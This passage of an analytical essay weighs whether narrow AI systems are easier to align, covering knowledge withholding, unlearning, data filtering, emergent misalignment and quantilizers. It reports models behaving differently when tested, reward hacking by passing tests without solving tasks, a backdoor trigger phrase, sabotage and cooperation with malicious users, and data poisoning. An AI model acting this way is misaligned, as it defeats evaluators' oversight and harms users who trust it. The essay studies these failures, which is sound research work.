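The formula also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. This may be false of a model that can detect a test, and more tests won't solve the problem. The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists this ability among the current obstacles to evaluating frontier models. A run of tests without failures is stronger evidence of how an accounts system will behave in use if the system has no information about developers or tests. Stronger evidence helps developers find and correct misalignment, but does not itself make the system better aligned.

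### The system may lack the knowledge to do harm

A system needs knowledge of people to plan a deception, and other kinds of harm also require particular knowledge. Even a strong chess engine has none of this knowledge.

Researchers have considered withholding knowledge from much more capable systems. Arbital describes a "behaviorist genie", an AI with a deep understanding of the material world that models human minds only in very limited ways, if at all. It might be able to invent new machines but not predict which lie an engineer would believe. A related idea, "epistemic exclusion", is to build an AI that never learns a chosen fact, such as what is in someone's basement, however much else it learns.

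How much protection a narrow range of skills offers depends on which knowledge the system lacks, and it offers little when one of the remaining skills is itself dangerous. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would regulate an expert virology system more strictly even if it were narrow and only answered questions, because someone could use the answers to make a weapon.

A system can also harm people without the knowledge to plan it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that a recommendation algorithm can threaten a democracy just by suggesting content, if it amplifies hate speech and people act on it. The algorithm needs no concept of democracy or hatred to do this, because it only has to learn which posts keep people watching.

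Finally, some narrow jobs require broad knowledge. Aguirre observes that a fairly small AI system can drive with fair reliability, but driving reliably enough for public roads takes extensive knowledge of the world. For example, a car may have to avoid a mattress falling off a lorry even if nothing like that appeared in its training data. Developers would then have to give the system much of the knowledge they hoped to leave out.

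Even where developers can withhold the knowledge, doing so improves control more than alignment, because a system that would deceive its users if it knew how is still misaligned.

### Nobody runs the dangerous search

A planning system searches through possible actions, predicts what each would lead to and chooses the one with the best score. Developers can try to ensure that this search never returns a harmful plan. Yudkowsky's encyclopedia entry *Limited AGI*, which he last updated in 2017, instead recommends "don't run the search". An AI with a limited task may need only limited powers, so its developers can leave out much of the planning that a more ambitious system would do.

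Suppose a general agent has to clear a backlog of disputed invoices and considers a million plans. A hundred are harmful, and a filter catches 99 of those. If the agent chose at random from the remaining plans, it would pick the harmful one about once in a million times. But it chooses the plan with the highest score, and the harmful plan may score highest because deleting the disputed invoices clears the backlog faster than resolving them.

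A system that considers only whether to pay, hold or pass on each invoice can't return a plan to delete the invoices. Likewise, a chess engine considers only chess moves, so making it search a hundred times as many will improve its play without ever leading it to a plan to bribe the referee. In principle, then, a system can become more capable within its domain without becoming able to produce this sort of plan.

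Yudkowsky lists two serious obstacles. The first is that more material and cognitive power would help with almost any goal, so an AI has a reason to acquire it in many different situations, and developers would have to prevent this in all of them. The second is that a general AI's abilities to think about cars and about planes can come from the same general machinery rather than separate hand-built modules, so developers can't simply make one weaker than the other. He is also sceptical of proposals to remove an AI's "drive" or "emotion", because they assume the system has a separable part that corresponds to the word.

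Language models have made the second obstacle more important. A chess engine's search is explicit code that a programmer can restrict, but a language model may work out a plan inside a network that nobody can fully read. A firm can limit an agent to three commands, but the model can still consider other plans or recommend one to a clerk. The argument is therefore strong for systems like chess engines, where people can inspect the list of possible actions, and much weaker for a general model that is limited only in the commands it can issue.

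### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre bases his proposals for regulation on the same three properties that the 2026 Singapore Consensus distinguishes: autonomy, generality and intelligence. He argues that the most acute risks arise where all three are high. Only humans currently combine them at that level, and he thinks an AI that did so could replace people wholesale.

He would impose strict liability on developers of such systems, making them responsible for harm even if no one proved fault. The liability would also be "joint and several", so everyone responsible for the product could be liable and they would have to divide it among themselves. Developers could avoid this liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they had sufficient guarantees of safety and control. A self-driving car, for example, would remain under existing regulation because it is autonomous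 but narrow.

Aguirre argues that generality makes AI unpredictable. Language models learn many tasks by predicting text, so they can acquire abilities that their developers neither expected nor intended, as GPT-4 did. A chess program may make a move that nobody foresaw, but it will still only play chess.

He also defines narrow AI as AI that is like conventional software in its predictability and range. If we accept this definition, the premise is partly true by definition, because a system must be predictable to count as narrow. If "narrow" means only that a system does few tasks, as it does here, the claim that narrow systems are more predictable needs evidence. The recommendation algorithm does one task, but people have still had trouble predicting its effects.

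The claim that danger is concentrated in systems that combine all three properties has less support. Aguirre illustrates it with examples but doesn't measure how much each property contributes. He also concedes that the properties are hard to separate, because greatly increasing one tends to increase the others. For example, it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous.

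The 2026 Singapore Consensus reproduces his diagram and describes how developers can limit autonomy with sandboxes, generality with machine unlearning, and intelligence by using a system no more capable than the task requires. It rates the loss-of-control risk from a hypothetical self-driving car as negligible because the car would not be general. This judgement is plausible, and many experts put their names to the document, but the document offers no experiment or detailed argument for it.

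Its method for limiting generality is also milder than the name suggests. A language model that had unlearned how to make biological weapons would still write contracts, book flights and understand office politics. It would be almost as general as before, so we would learn little from successful unlearning about whether narrow systems are easier to align.

### The "pick two" conjecture

According to a related conjecture, an AI can fully excel at only two of generality, agency and alignment, where agency means choosing and pursuing goals and is close to autonomy. An "oracle" that answers questions on any subject lacks agency, while a self-driving car lacks generality. If the conjecture is right, a system with both will be hard to align.

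The support for this conjecture consists of existing systems that seem to fit it. The conjecture is useful for comparing designs, but the same examples would fit other explanations equally well. For instance, it leaves out capability. General agents may be hard to align because they can carry out long and difficult plans, and an equally capable narrow agent might be just as hard to align.

It is also unclear what it means for a narrow agent to be aligned. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo counts as aligned because its developers wanted it to win and it does, but winning at Go raises few of the problems that alignment researchers worry about. The conjecture also applies to current methods, and its supporters accept that future research might make it possible to have all three.

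### Audits and attacks

El-Mhamdi and colleagues make a more practical case, based on computer security. They call a system general if outside users can ask it to do many tasks. A specialised component does one defined job, so engineers can test it, attack it and sometimes prove it correct without studying the whole system. Their example is SHA-256, a function whose only job is to turn any file into a short digital fingerprint. This specialisation helped researchers study it thoroughly for decades and made it a core part of modern software.

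Engineers can also work out the few permissions a specialised component needs. A model that reads invoices needs the invoice and some computing power, but not the internet, a webcam or the firm's other files. An attacker who takes over the model can then damage only what it has access to.

They also argue that large general models are easier to attack. Developers usually give models broad abilities by training them on enormous collections of web pages, some from dubious sources. A page planted to corrupt the model is harder to spot among such varied material. A model that accepts longer inputs also gives attackers more room to write prompts that bypass its safeguards.

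The number of parameters also matters, because a common defence against malicious training examples is to discard data that looks unusual. Suppose each honest example pushes every parameter up or down by about one unit at random. An honest example is then typically about one unit from the average in a model with one parameter, but about 1,000 units away in a model with a million, because distance grows with the square root of the number of parameters. In the larger model, a malicious example can be 1,000 units off in a single harmful direction and look no more unusual than the honest ones.

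That is an argument against large models, and large models are not always general. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that a system may have trillions of parameters and only recommend content, which would make it specialised under their definition. The definition also depends on what users can request, so a bookkeeping product built on a general model could count as specialised too. Auditing what the product offers users would be easy, but it would miss most of what an attacker might exploit.

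The statistical case for generality is stronger than the paper's overall conclusion suggests. Stein's paradox shows that estimating three or more quantities together, such as the average cost of a firm's invoices, flights and repairs, can give a lower expected total error than estimating each from its own data, whatever the true values are. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that joint learning can take more computing power and that one source of bad data can then corrupt everything. Both points are fair, but the result still suggests that specialised systems may sometimes be less accurate, even if they are easier to audit.

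### Harmless systems may only be incapable

The clean safety record of narrow systems is weak evidence that they are easier to align, because a system can also have a clean record if it is unable to misbehave. A pocket calculator, for example, has never lied, but only because it is unable to. To learn whether narrowness helps with alignment, we have to look at what narrow systems do when they could misbehave.

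In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles, hitting them repeatedly. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average. This is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. The developers specified the wrong goal even though the agent had only one game to play.

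In the coin-collecting experiment described earlier, the reward was correct but the agent still learned the wrong goal, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The agent made this mistake much less often when the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels. This supports the argument about testing, because in a small game people can notice that the coin is always in the same place and move it. A large collection of web text may contain thousands of such coincidences that nobody has noticed.

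Later work found both problems in general models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers prompted the language model Gopher with examples in which it asked for the value of any unknown number before doing a sum. Gopher then asked a pointless question even when a sum had no unknowns. In 2025, OpenAI researchers caught a model cheating on programming tasks. It wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning and produced code that passed the tests without solving the problem.

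The boat agent found its trick by trial and error, whereas the programming model reasoned about how its work would be scored. A general model can therefore plan ways to cheat that a narrow one cannot. But the programming model was also far more capable than the boat agent, so the comparison doesn't show that generality caused the difference.

Narrow systems can also have weaknesses that people would not expect from their performance. In 2022, researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and the new program eventually won more than 97% of their games. Amateurs could beat the new program, but it had learned to get KataGo to form a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly rated as safe until it was too late to save them. A strong amateur on the team then learned the method and used it to beat top programs himself. In 2024, researchers tested three defences, including extra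 training on such positions, and found new attacks that beat each defended program in most games.

This was a mistake and not misalignment, because KataGo's moves were still aimed at winning, but it does show a limit of random testing. KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself, but its ordinary opponents were not looking for positions that it misjudged. A fraudster could look for invoice layouts that a narrow system misreads, and 3,000 clean tests on last year's invoices would not rule out success. General models have similar weaknesses, since attackers regularly get past their safeguards, so the Go results are more a warning against complacency about narrow systems than evidence against the premise that they may be easier to align.

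### Generality can help a system understand instructions

Suppose a manager asks for the backlog of invoices to be gone before Friday's audit. A new clerk knows what an audit is for and what would embarrass the firm, so she understands that she shouldn't delete the invoices, pay them all unchecked or move them to another folder. A system trained only on invoices doesn't know these things, so its developers would have to anticipate each bad way of clearing the backlog.

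General language models are much better at this. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that models were in "something of a sweet spot", able to understand what people want but not to plan elaborate deceptions. The claim about deception now looks less accurate, because the 2026 Singapore Consensus reports strategic dishonesty in recent frontier models, though it also finds that they make fewer accidental factual errors than before.

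Well before today's models existed, researchers disagreed about how much an obedient system needs to know about people. In the discussion below Arbital's article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that an AI could carry out instructions without being able to predict its user well. To obey an order to do no harm, for example, it would have to predict what the user would call harm. The reply was that a cautious AI might make a burrito without being able to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making. It could try to avoid any needless side effects and report the large ones for a person to check. This approach would produce some unnecessary checks, but it might be far easier to teach than all of human values.

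Christiano answered that errors in predicting people would mostly be harmless. An AI does not need a subtle understanding of human values to predict that its user would object to being killed. Language models give his view some support, because they now gain a good grasp of what people want from ordinary training on text. But the same understanding would help a misaligned system deceive people.

The cautious approach works for the accounts department when the instructions are simple. A system that can only pay, hold or pass on an invoice needs no information about audits, because none of those actions would destroy audit evidence. A system with more freedom to act needs more information about what the firm wants.

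A developer could also combine general understanding with narrow ability. Aguirre expects that developers with a fixed computing budget might use half of it to train a general model and half to make that model extremely capable in a narrower range of tasks. Such a model would probably understand the manager's request, but it would lose the protection that comes from not knowing about people. Alternatively, a general model could translate the request into one of a dozen fixed orders for a narrow system, and a clerk could check that it chose the right order.

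## Whether useful abilities can be had without dangerous ones

The third premise is that developers can give a system useful abilities without dangerous ones. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a system helps little if the system can then no longer do its job. Whether developers can separate the two kinds of ability seems to depend heavily on which abilities are involved.

### Red cars and blue cars

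In September 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky held a written debate about how hard it would be to align advanced AI. Ngo thought developers might build AI that understood the world much better than people do but was much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Such a system could help with scientific problems, including alignment, before anyone built one that could seize power.

Yudkowsky replied with the analogy of a developer who wants a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Training it only on red cars won't work, because steering and braking don't depend on a car's color. The developer could teach the system to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to drive them. Yudkowsky thought that people who propose an AI that does one thing and not another often don't know what the two things have in common.

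Yudkowsky offered two pieces of evidence. First, the human brain has areas for vision and movement but none for designing cars, so people must design cars with abilities that evolved for other purposes. Second, the language model GPT-3 had generalised across subjects more than he had expected, and far more than the economist Robin Hanson had expected, since Hanson thought AI would need separate training in many domains.

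Ngo answered that training can leave a system much worse at seizing power than at science. Evolution selected people for skills like gaining control of their tribe, and hardly at all for doing science. An AI trained mainly on scientific questions could have the opposite strengths. In a later discussion, he pointed out that humans took over the planet before anyone had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and hoped that AI would do things in a different order. One reader objected that people may simply have cared more about power than about prime numbers, which would make the order weak evidence about their abilities.

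Ngo did not expect an AI that made major scientific discoveries to be narrow by the standards of the time. He also conceded that his argument would eventually stop helping, because a sufficiently general and capable system could seize power even if it were worse at that than at anything else.

Yudkowsky agreed that science might be easier for an AI than taking over the world, but said that people who don't know what the two have in common will overestimate how much science they can get from an AI without also making it able to take over. Ngo said people can also make the opposite error of lumping abilities together because nobody knows how they work. Yudkowsky agreed that this happens too. Someone who had never heard of separate brain areas for sight and hearing would assume that any mind with one sense had the other.

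Driving red cars and driving blue cars are an extreme case because the two skills are almost identical. Driving and playing chess are much less alike. In his encyclopedia entry on limited AI, Yudkowsky notes that knowing which abilities will naturally be separate requires a good understanding of a system's internal processes. Nobody understands a large language model that well, so the evidence has to come from building and testing systems.

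Later progress in AI has partly tested one of Ngo's examples. He imagined an agent that had learned to run experiments lasting hours or days but lost track of what it was doing after a week, because nobody had trained it to remember for longer. Yudkowsky replied that Transformer-XL, an early language model, had trained on passages of roughly 380 tokens (short pieces of text) and still worked on passages of about 4,000. Since then, METR has found that the length of tasks models can complete has grown from minutes to at least 16 hours. Ngo's agent may well have been possible, but developers had strong commercial reasons to train models to keep track of longer tasks.

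### A system that only proves theorems

Ngo and Yudkowsky used mathematics as their test case. Ngo imagined one AI that proposes theorems and another that is trained to prove them until it is far better than any person. He expected that it could reach this level without acquiring goals about the outside world.

Yudkowsky thought this underestimated what proving theorems involves. Human mathematicians reuse mental abilities that evolved for making tools and dealing with other people. They also pursue goals, looking for intermediate results that would help them reach the final one. But he thought a machine might instead memorise an enormous number of fairly shallow patterns by practising against itself, and a separate search program like AlphaZero's could guide it towards a proof. He wasn't sure this would work, but his view of intelligence didn't rule it out.

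He considered science more dangerous than mathematics, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world. An AI that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would still be safer than one that designed experiments. Designing an experiment is already a kind of planning, because the system must work out which actions would produce a result that distinguishes between two hypotheses. Ngo thought this ability was more a matter of degree and depended on the system's training data.

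Mathematics is close to the best case for getting useful abilities without dangerous ones, because a theorem prover needs no information about people and a computer can check its answers. Yudkowsky still doubted whether theorems alone could do enough to protect the world from more dangerous AI.

### How machines came to prove hard theorems

AlphaProof is probably the closest thing to Ngo's prover. Google DeepMind built it to write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It learned from code and mathematical text, and then by trial and error on millions of formal problems. In 2024, AlphaProof and a second specialised program for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and scored one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some of the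 proofs took days.

A year later, OpenAI reached a gold-medal score with a language model. One of its developers, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, contrasted it with earlier AIs that took years of work to master a single game, and stressed that this model was not specific to the Olympiad. Specialised systems were still keeping up in 2025. Harmonic's Aristotle, which writes its proofs in Lean, also solved five of the six problems that year.

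In 2026, general-purpose models produced the leading results. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* dots on a sheet of paper can be exactly one unit apart, and guessed that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. The model found arrangements with more pairs than he thought possible. *OpenAI solved an 80-year-old puzzle*, in The Telegraph India, quotes the company's statement that this was a general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics or equipped to search for proofs.

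Later, an internal version of Astra solved or made substantial progress on ten more long-standing problems, in areas from sphere packing to quantum computing. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, based on the price the company charged for an existing model. In September, OpenAI said it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids can break down. The solution took 10,000 AI agents and 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports that by late November, mathematicians thought the proof looked correct but had not fully vetted it.

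In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an attempt on about 4,000 problems. Nearly all of these results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating that claim as unverified until others could use the model and replicate the results.

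Then, in November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude. Within a day, volunteers had compared its theorem with the standard statement of the hypothesis and run several independent checking programs on the proof. All the programs accepted it, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

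### What the mathematics shows about separating abilities

Ngo seems to have been right about the order of events, since AI proved the Riemann hypothesis while people were still running the world. He had also observed in 2021 that AI systems far less general than people expected had mastered chess, Go and protein folding, and he thought this trend would continue through theorem-proving and programming. But in mathematics, general models overtook the specialized ones. One of these general models, Astra, also learns unfamiliar games and completes long office projects, as earlier sections described.

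Proving theorems may not require such breadth. Developers had already spent enormous sums on general models for other reasons, so getting mathematical ability from them added little cost. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that the mathematician Thomas Bloom attributed the model's success on Erdős's problem to its patience and its familiarity with a vast range of technical methods. The key methods came from algebraic number theory, which few people would have tried on a problem about points in a plane. This breadth is within mathematics, so a model that had studied all of mathematics and nothing about people might have found the same solution, but apparently nobody has trained one on a comparable scale.

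The Riemann proof comes closest to the case Yudkowsky had in mind, since it is machine-readable and no human yet fully understands it, but it was produced quite differently. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge set the direction by adapting a 1969 proof of a similar statement, and that he credits Claude with the crucial steps. The Navier–Stokes effort was even less like the sealed-off program with a list of theorems that Yudkowsky described. Ten thousand agents worked on one problem for 88 hours, so they had to divide up work and combine results, skills that transfer to other projects.

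After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky called the problem the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In 2021, he had said that he could accept an AI proving it before any catastrophe, and that designing molecular machinery was a different order of problem. The two remarks may be compatible, because a proof from a specialised prover would reveal little about any other ability, while a proof from a general model could be a sign of what else the model can do. But Understanding AI raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't reach far beyond mathematics and coding, in which case an AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

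Some dangerous abilities improved over the same period. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now surpass PhD-level experts on some tests related to biological and chemical misuse. New models also helped people find over 1,000% more real security holes in some critical software. This timing fits the red-car argument, but developers were training models on more of everything, so unrelated abilities could also have improved together.

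### Why scores on different tests rise together

Language models that score high on one test usually score high on others, so a model's score on general knowledge questions is a good guide to its score in mathematics. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of dozens of models on common tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They looked for the combined score that best accounts for the differences between models. It accounted for about 80% of the variation, and three such scores together accounted for about 97%.

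The pattern extends to dangerous knowledge. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared models' general capability with their results on tests meant to measure safety. One test covers knowledge that would help someone make biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and models that were more capable in general tended to have more of it.

Such correlations are weaker evidence for the red-car argument than they may appear, because they show only what happens when nobody tries to separate the abilities. Suppose ten developers train models on the same mixture of web pages, and each uses twice as much text as the last. The models' chemistry and law scores will rise together almost perfectly. Yet any of the developers might be able to delete the chemistry pages without affecting its model's law score.

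Models also differ in ways that a single score misses. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a second pattern, which he called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's models show it most strongly. These models do better at agentic tasks than their general level would suggest, and worse at mathematics and interpreting images. Developers' choices can therefore make a model stronger in some abilities and weaker in others, as Ngo expected. But the effect is modest, and a model with slightly weaker mathematics is still very good at it.

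### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can be built without knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from all the text, and the others from filtered versions.

The filter has two stages. First, a program searches each document for terms from a list compiled from about 24,000 scientific documents on risky topics. About 91% of documents have too few of these terms to raise concern and go straight into the training data. The rest go to a small language model, which uses the whole text to assess whether each document is actually about a risky topic. Because the first stage takes little computation and clears most documents, the whole process used less than 1%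 of the computing power needed for training.

In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded everything the word list had flagged. This removed 8.4% of the documents from the main part of training and 9.4% from a shorter final part with higher-quality text. Many of the discarded documents were probably harmless. Using both stages removed only 5% of the documents from the final part, so the second stage cleared nearly half of those flagged.

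The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions on topics such as how viruses become more infectious. The questions are not themselves dangerous, but people who could answer them would know more of what a weapon-maker needs. The original test is easy to game, since a model that always picks the longest of the four answers scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side.

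In the harder format, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored below the unfiltered model but above chance. In ordinary models, knowledge of dangerous biology had risen with general ability. Filtering took little compute and reduced that knowledge with no apparent loss on tests of other subjects, common sense or reading comprehension.

The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The researchers fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the material they had filtered out. The filtered models still resisted this training better than models with other safeguards, which people can usually undo within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not bring back any of the filtered knowledge, but it quickly weakened "circuit breaking", a leading safeguard that trains a model to scramble its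 internal processing of harmful material.

The models resisted an attack that took about 17 hours on two specialised chips and used less than 0.06% as much text as their original training. Someone with far more text and computing power could presumably teach a model the missing biology through ordinary training.

Putting the information in the prompt is much easier. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with a question. The filter had removed facts but left the models able to read and use them. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the supplied text, so the two safeguards complemented each other. However, none of the models withstood an attack that combined extra training with supplied text.

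An agent with a web browser can recover any fact that filtering removed if it is easy to find online. The researchers point out that a person could look it up too, so the model may offer little extra help. Filtering offers more protection when the information is scattered or hard to get. It can also let a developer control access, for example by connecting a filtered model to a biology database only when a trusted scientist is using it.

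The experiment doesn't show whether filtering would work as well on a much larger model, which might infer missing facts from related ones. It also tested knowledge of facts, not the ability to carry out a laboratory project. Biology is also well suited to filtering, because few people outside the field need to know how a virus becomes more infectious. Filtering out knowledge of fraud would be harder, because the filter would flag auditing manuals, court judgments and tax guidance, which are some of the documents an accounts system needs most.

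### Removing knowledge after training

Developers have to filter training data before they know what a model will be able to do, and changing the filter means training the model again. Removing knowledge from a finished model, known as unlearning, would be much more convenient. But much of this removal has proved reversible, because a model can stop showing an ability without losing it. In the Singapore document, Bengio and colleagues still list reliable unlearning as a research priority.

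Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found a way to make the removal of unwanted knowledge more durable. They first apply an ordinary unlearning method, so that the model stops using the knowledge but may still contain it. Then they train a second model to imitate the first one's outputs. The second model starts either from random weights or from a copy of the first model partly scrambled with random noise. Since the first model no longer displays the unwanted knowledge, the second has little opportunity to learn it.

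The researchers tested this on small models. They removed Korean from a model that could also use English, and in another experiment they removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction. At its strongest setting, the method resisted retraining as well as perfect filtering would have, while using 60–80% of the computing power needed to train a new model from scratch. However, O'Brien and colleagues note that the largest of these models had only 500 million parameters and that the attacks lasted at most 500 steps.

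The arithmetic experiment is a small piece of evidence that developers can separate skills as well as facts. It helps that multiplication problems are easy to identify. A developer who wanted to remove a model's ability to deceive would first have to decide which outputs displayed it.

Another approach is to control where a model stores what it learns. Developers reserve part of the network for the unwanted subject. Whenever a training document covers that subject, they update only the reserved weights. After training, they delete those weights.

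In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this on a small model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. Restoring the biology knowledge took seven times as many steps of extra training after they deleted the reserved weights as after a standard unlearning method. Their approach also worked better than filtering when some biology articles were mislabelled. When a filter misses an article, its contents spread through the whole model. A network with reserved weights already stores biology there, so it tends to put some of the unlabelled material there too.

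This would suit a developer who wanted to sell two versions of a model, one with knowledge of biology and one without. But somebody still has to decide what counts as part of a subject, and most of the documents on that subject have to be recognisable as such.

### Narrow training can have broad effects

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning a general model on a single job, a seemingly easy way to make a specialist, can change its behaviour far outside that job. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant writes code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model about unrelated topics, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly.

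The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans and gave a bored user dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. None of the 6,000 examples was about ruling the world or relieving boredom.

In a control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users said they needed it for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, so learning to write insecure code was evidently not enough to cause the effect. The effect depended on the assistant appearing to harm a user who trusted it, as it did in the original examples.

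They also trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The model gave misaligned answers to other questions when the phrase was present and behaved normally otherwise. A firm that tested such a model without knowing the phrase would find nothing wrong.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, later produced the same effect using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports instead of code. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found something similar in more realistic training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then rewarded it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned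 to cheat, and it also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users.

One explanation is that language models learn to imitate many kinds of people from their training text. A programmer who secretly leaves security holes in other people's code is probably malicious in other ways too, so training a model on such code may strengthen a malicious character as well as a coding habit. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found support for this in GPT-4o. A pattern of internal activity that they linked to toxic characters grew stronger in the misaligned models, and adjusting that pattern could increase or reduce the misalignment. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples could also restore good behaviour.

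Turner, Soligo and colleagues then tried to produce a model that gave bad advice about medicine and behaved well otherwise. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't reliably work. They succeeded only by penalizing the model whenever its answers changed outside medicine, and when they removed the penalty and trained further, the misalignment spread again. In this case, the broad change was easier for the model to learn than the narrow one. This experiment is probably the closest counterpart to the red and blue cars, although a tendency to misbehave spread rather than a new ability.

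The results suggest that an accounts department would take a risk by buying a general model that a supplier has fine-tuned on ledgers. If a dishonest clerk kept some of those ledgers, the model might learn to misbehave in other tasks as well as to make false entries. The firm would have to test the model's behaviour on tasks unrelated to the training examples.

The experiments don't show that a system trained narrowly from the start would behave the same way. Every model in them had already been trained on large amounts of general text and had learned something about what malicious people are like. The security-class experiment suggests this matters, because a model can only respond to the apparent intentions behind code if it has learned something about intentions. A system trained only on ledgers would probably copy the clerk's false entries, but it would have no general idea of a dishonest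 person to apply elsewhere.

That is a reason to expect less spread, but it doesn't show that there would be none. Researchers could test this by training a model only on computer code, with the comments programmers write to one another removed. They could then train it to leave security holes and check whether it also began to delete backups or hide errors. If the damage were limited to security holes, training a narrow system from the start would have a clear advantage over fine-tuning a general one.

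### Facts come apart more easily than skills

Developers can leave a set of facts out of a system's training data if they can recognise the documents that contain those facts and the system's other work doesn't depend on them. Both conditions hold fairly well for the details of dangerous viruses. They hold even better for whole subjects when a developer trains a separate system for one task, which is why a chess engine can be built without any information about chemistry.

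Planning is hard to keep out of an AI system's training data, and most office work needs it. Recipes, legal arguments and computer programs all contain examples of someone working towards a goal in steps, so a developer who removed every such document would have little left to train on. Useful reasoning is also hard to separate from dangerous reasoning. An accounts agent that can detect an inconsistency in a supplier's story can use much the same ability to make its own false story consistent.

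Knowledge of people is harder to classify as useful or dangerous. An agent doesn't need it to match invoices but does need it to settle disputes, and it could use largely the same ability to manipulate a supplier. Ngo's reply still partly applies, because a system could be good enough at predicting suppliers to settle a bill but not good enough to deceive an auditor for months. However, developers would have to keep it at that level on purpose, even though better negotiators would sell better.

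The premise therefore holds much better for misuse than for misalignment. A person who wants to make a weapon may need particular facts, and filtering can keep a model from supplying them. A misaligned system trying to avoid correction would rely mainly on planning, reasoning and its understanding of people. A general model trained without any text about viruses could still predict which pages of a report an auditor would probably skip.

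## Limiting optimisation, planning or agency instead of generality

Most office work needs planning and some knowledge of people, so developers can't easily leave either out of a useful system. They could instead keep both and limit how the system uses them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists narrow knowledge as one of several ways to make agents less dangerous. Developers can also give an agent fewer actions to choose from, stop it from planning far ahead, or have another AI check what it proposes.

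Researchers have worked out in some detail three approaches that limit an AI system's optimisation, planning or agency without restricting it to a narrow range of tasks. A quantilizer doesn't search for the best possible action. MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, removes an agent's incentive to learn long plans that people can't understand. Scientist AI would answer questions on any subject without goals of its own.

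### Quantilizers

*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example of the problem that MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor wanted to solve. An AI instructed only to make as much money as possible on the stock market might cause a crash. The harder it searches for the most profitable plan, the more likely it is to find one that its developers forgot to rule out.

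Taylor's quantilizer, which she presented in 2016, picks a good action at random instead of the best one:

1. Developers choose a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each action if someone they already trust were choosing. For an accounts system, it could come from records of what clerks do.
2. They choose a fraction *q*. The system scores all the actions and keeps the best-scoring ones that together make up a share *q* of the base distribution.
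3. The system picks one of these at random, in the same proportions as before.

Suppose the base distribution consists of 100,000 equally likely plans for clearing a backlog of disputed invoices. As in the earlier example, the plan with the highest score is to delete the invoices, so a system that maximised its score would always choose it. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 keeps the best 1,000 plans and picks one at random, so the risk that it deletes the invoices is 1 in 1,000. With *q* = 0.0001 it keeps only ten plans, and the risk rises to 1 in 10.

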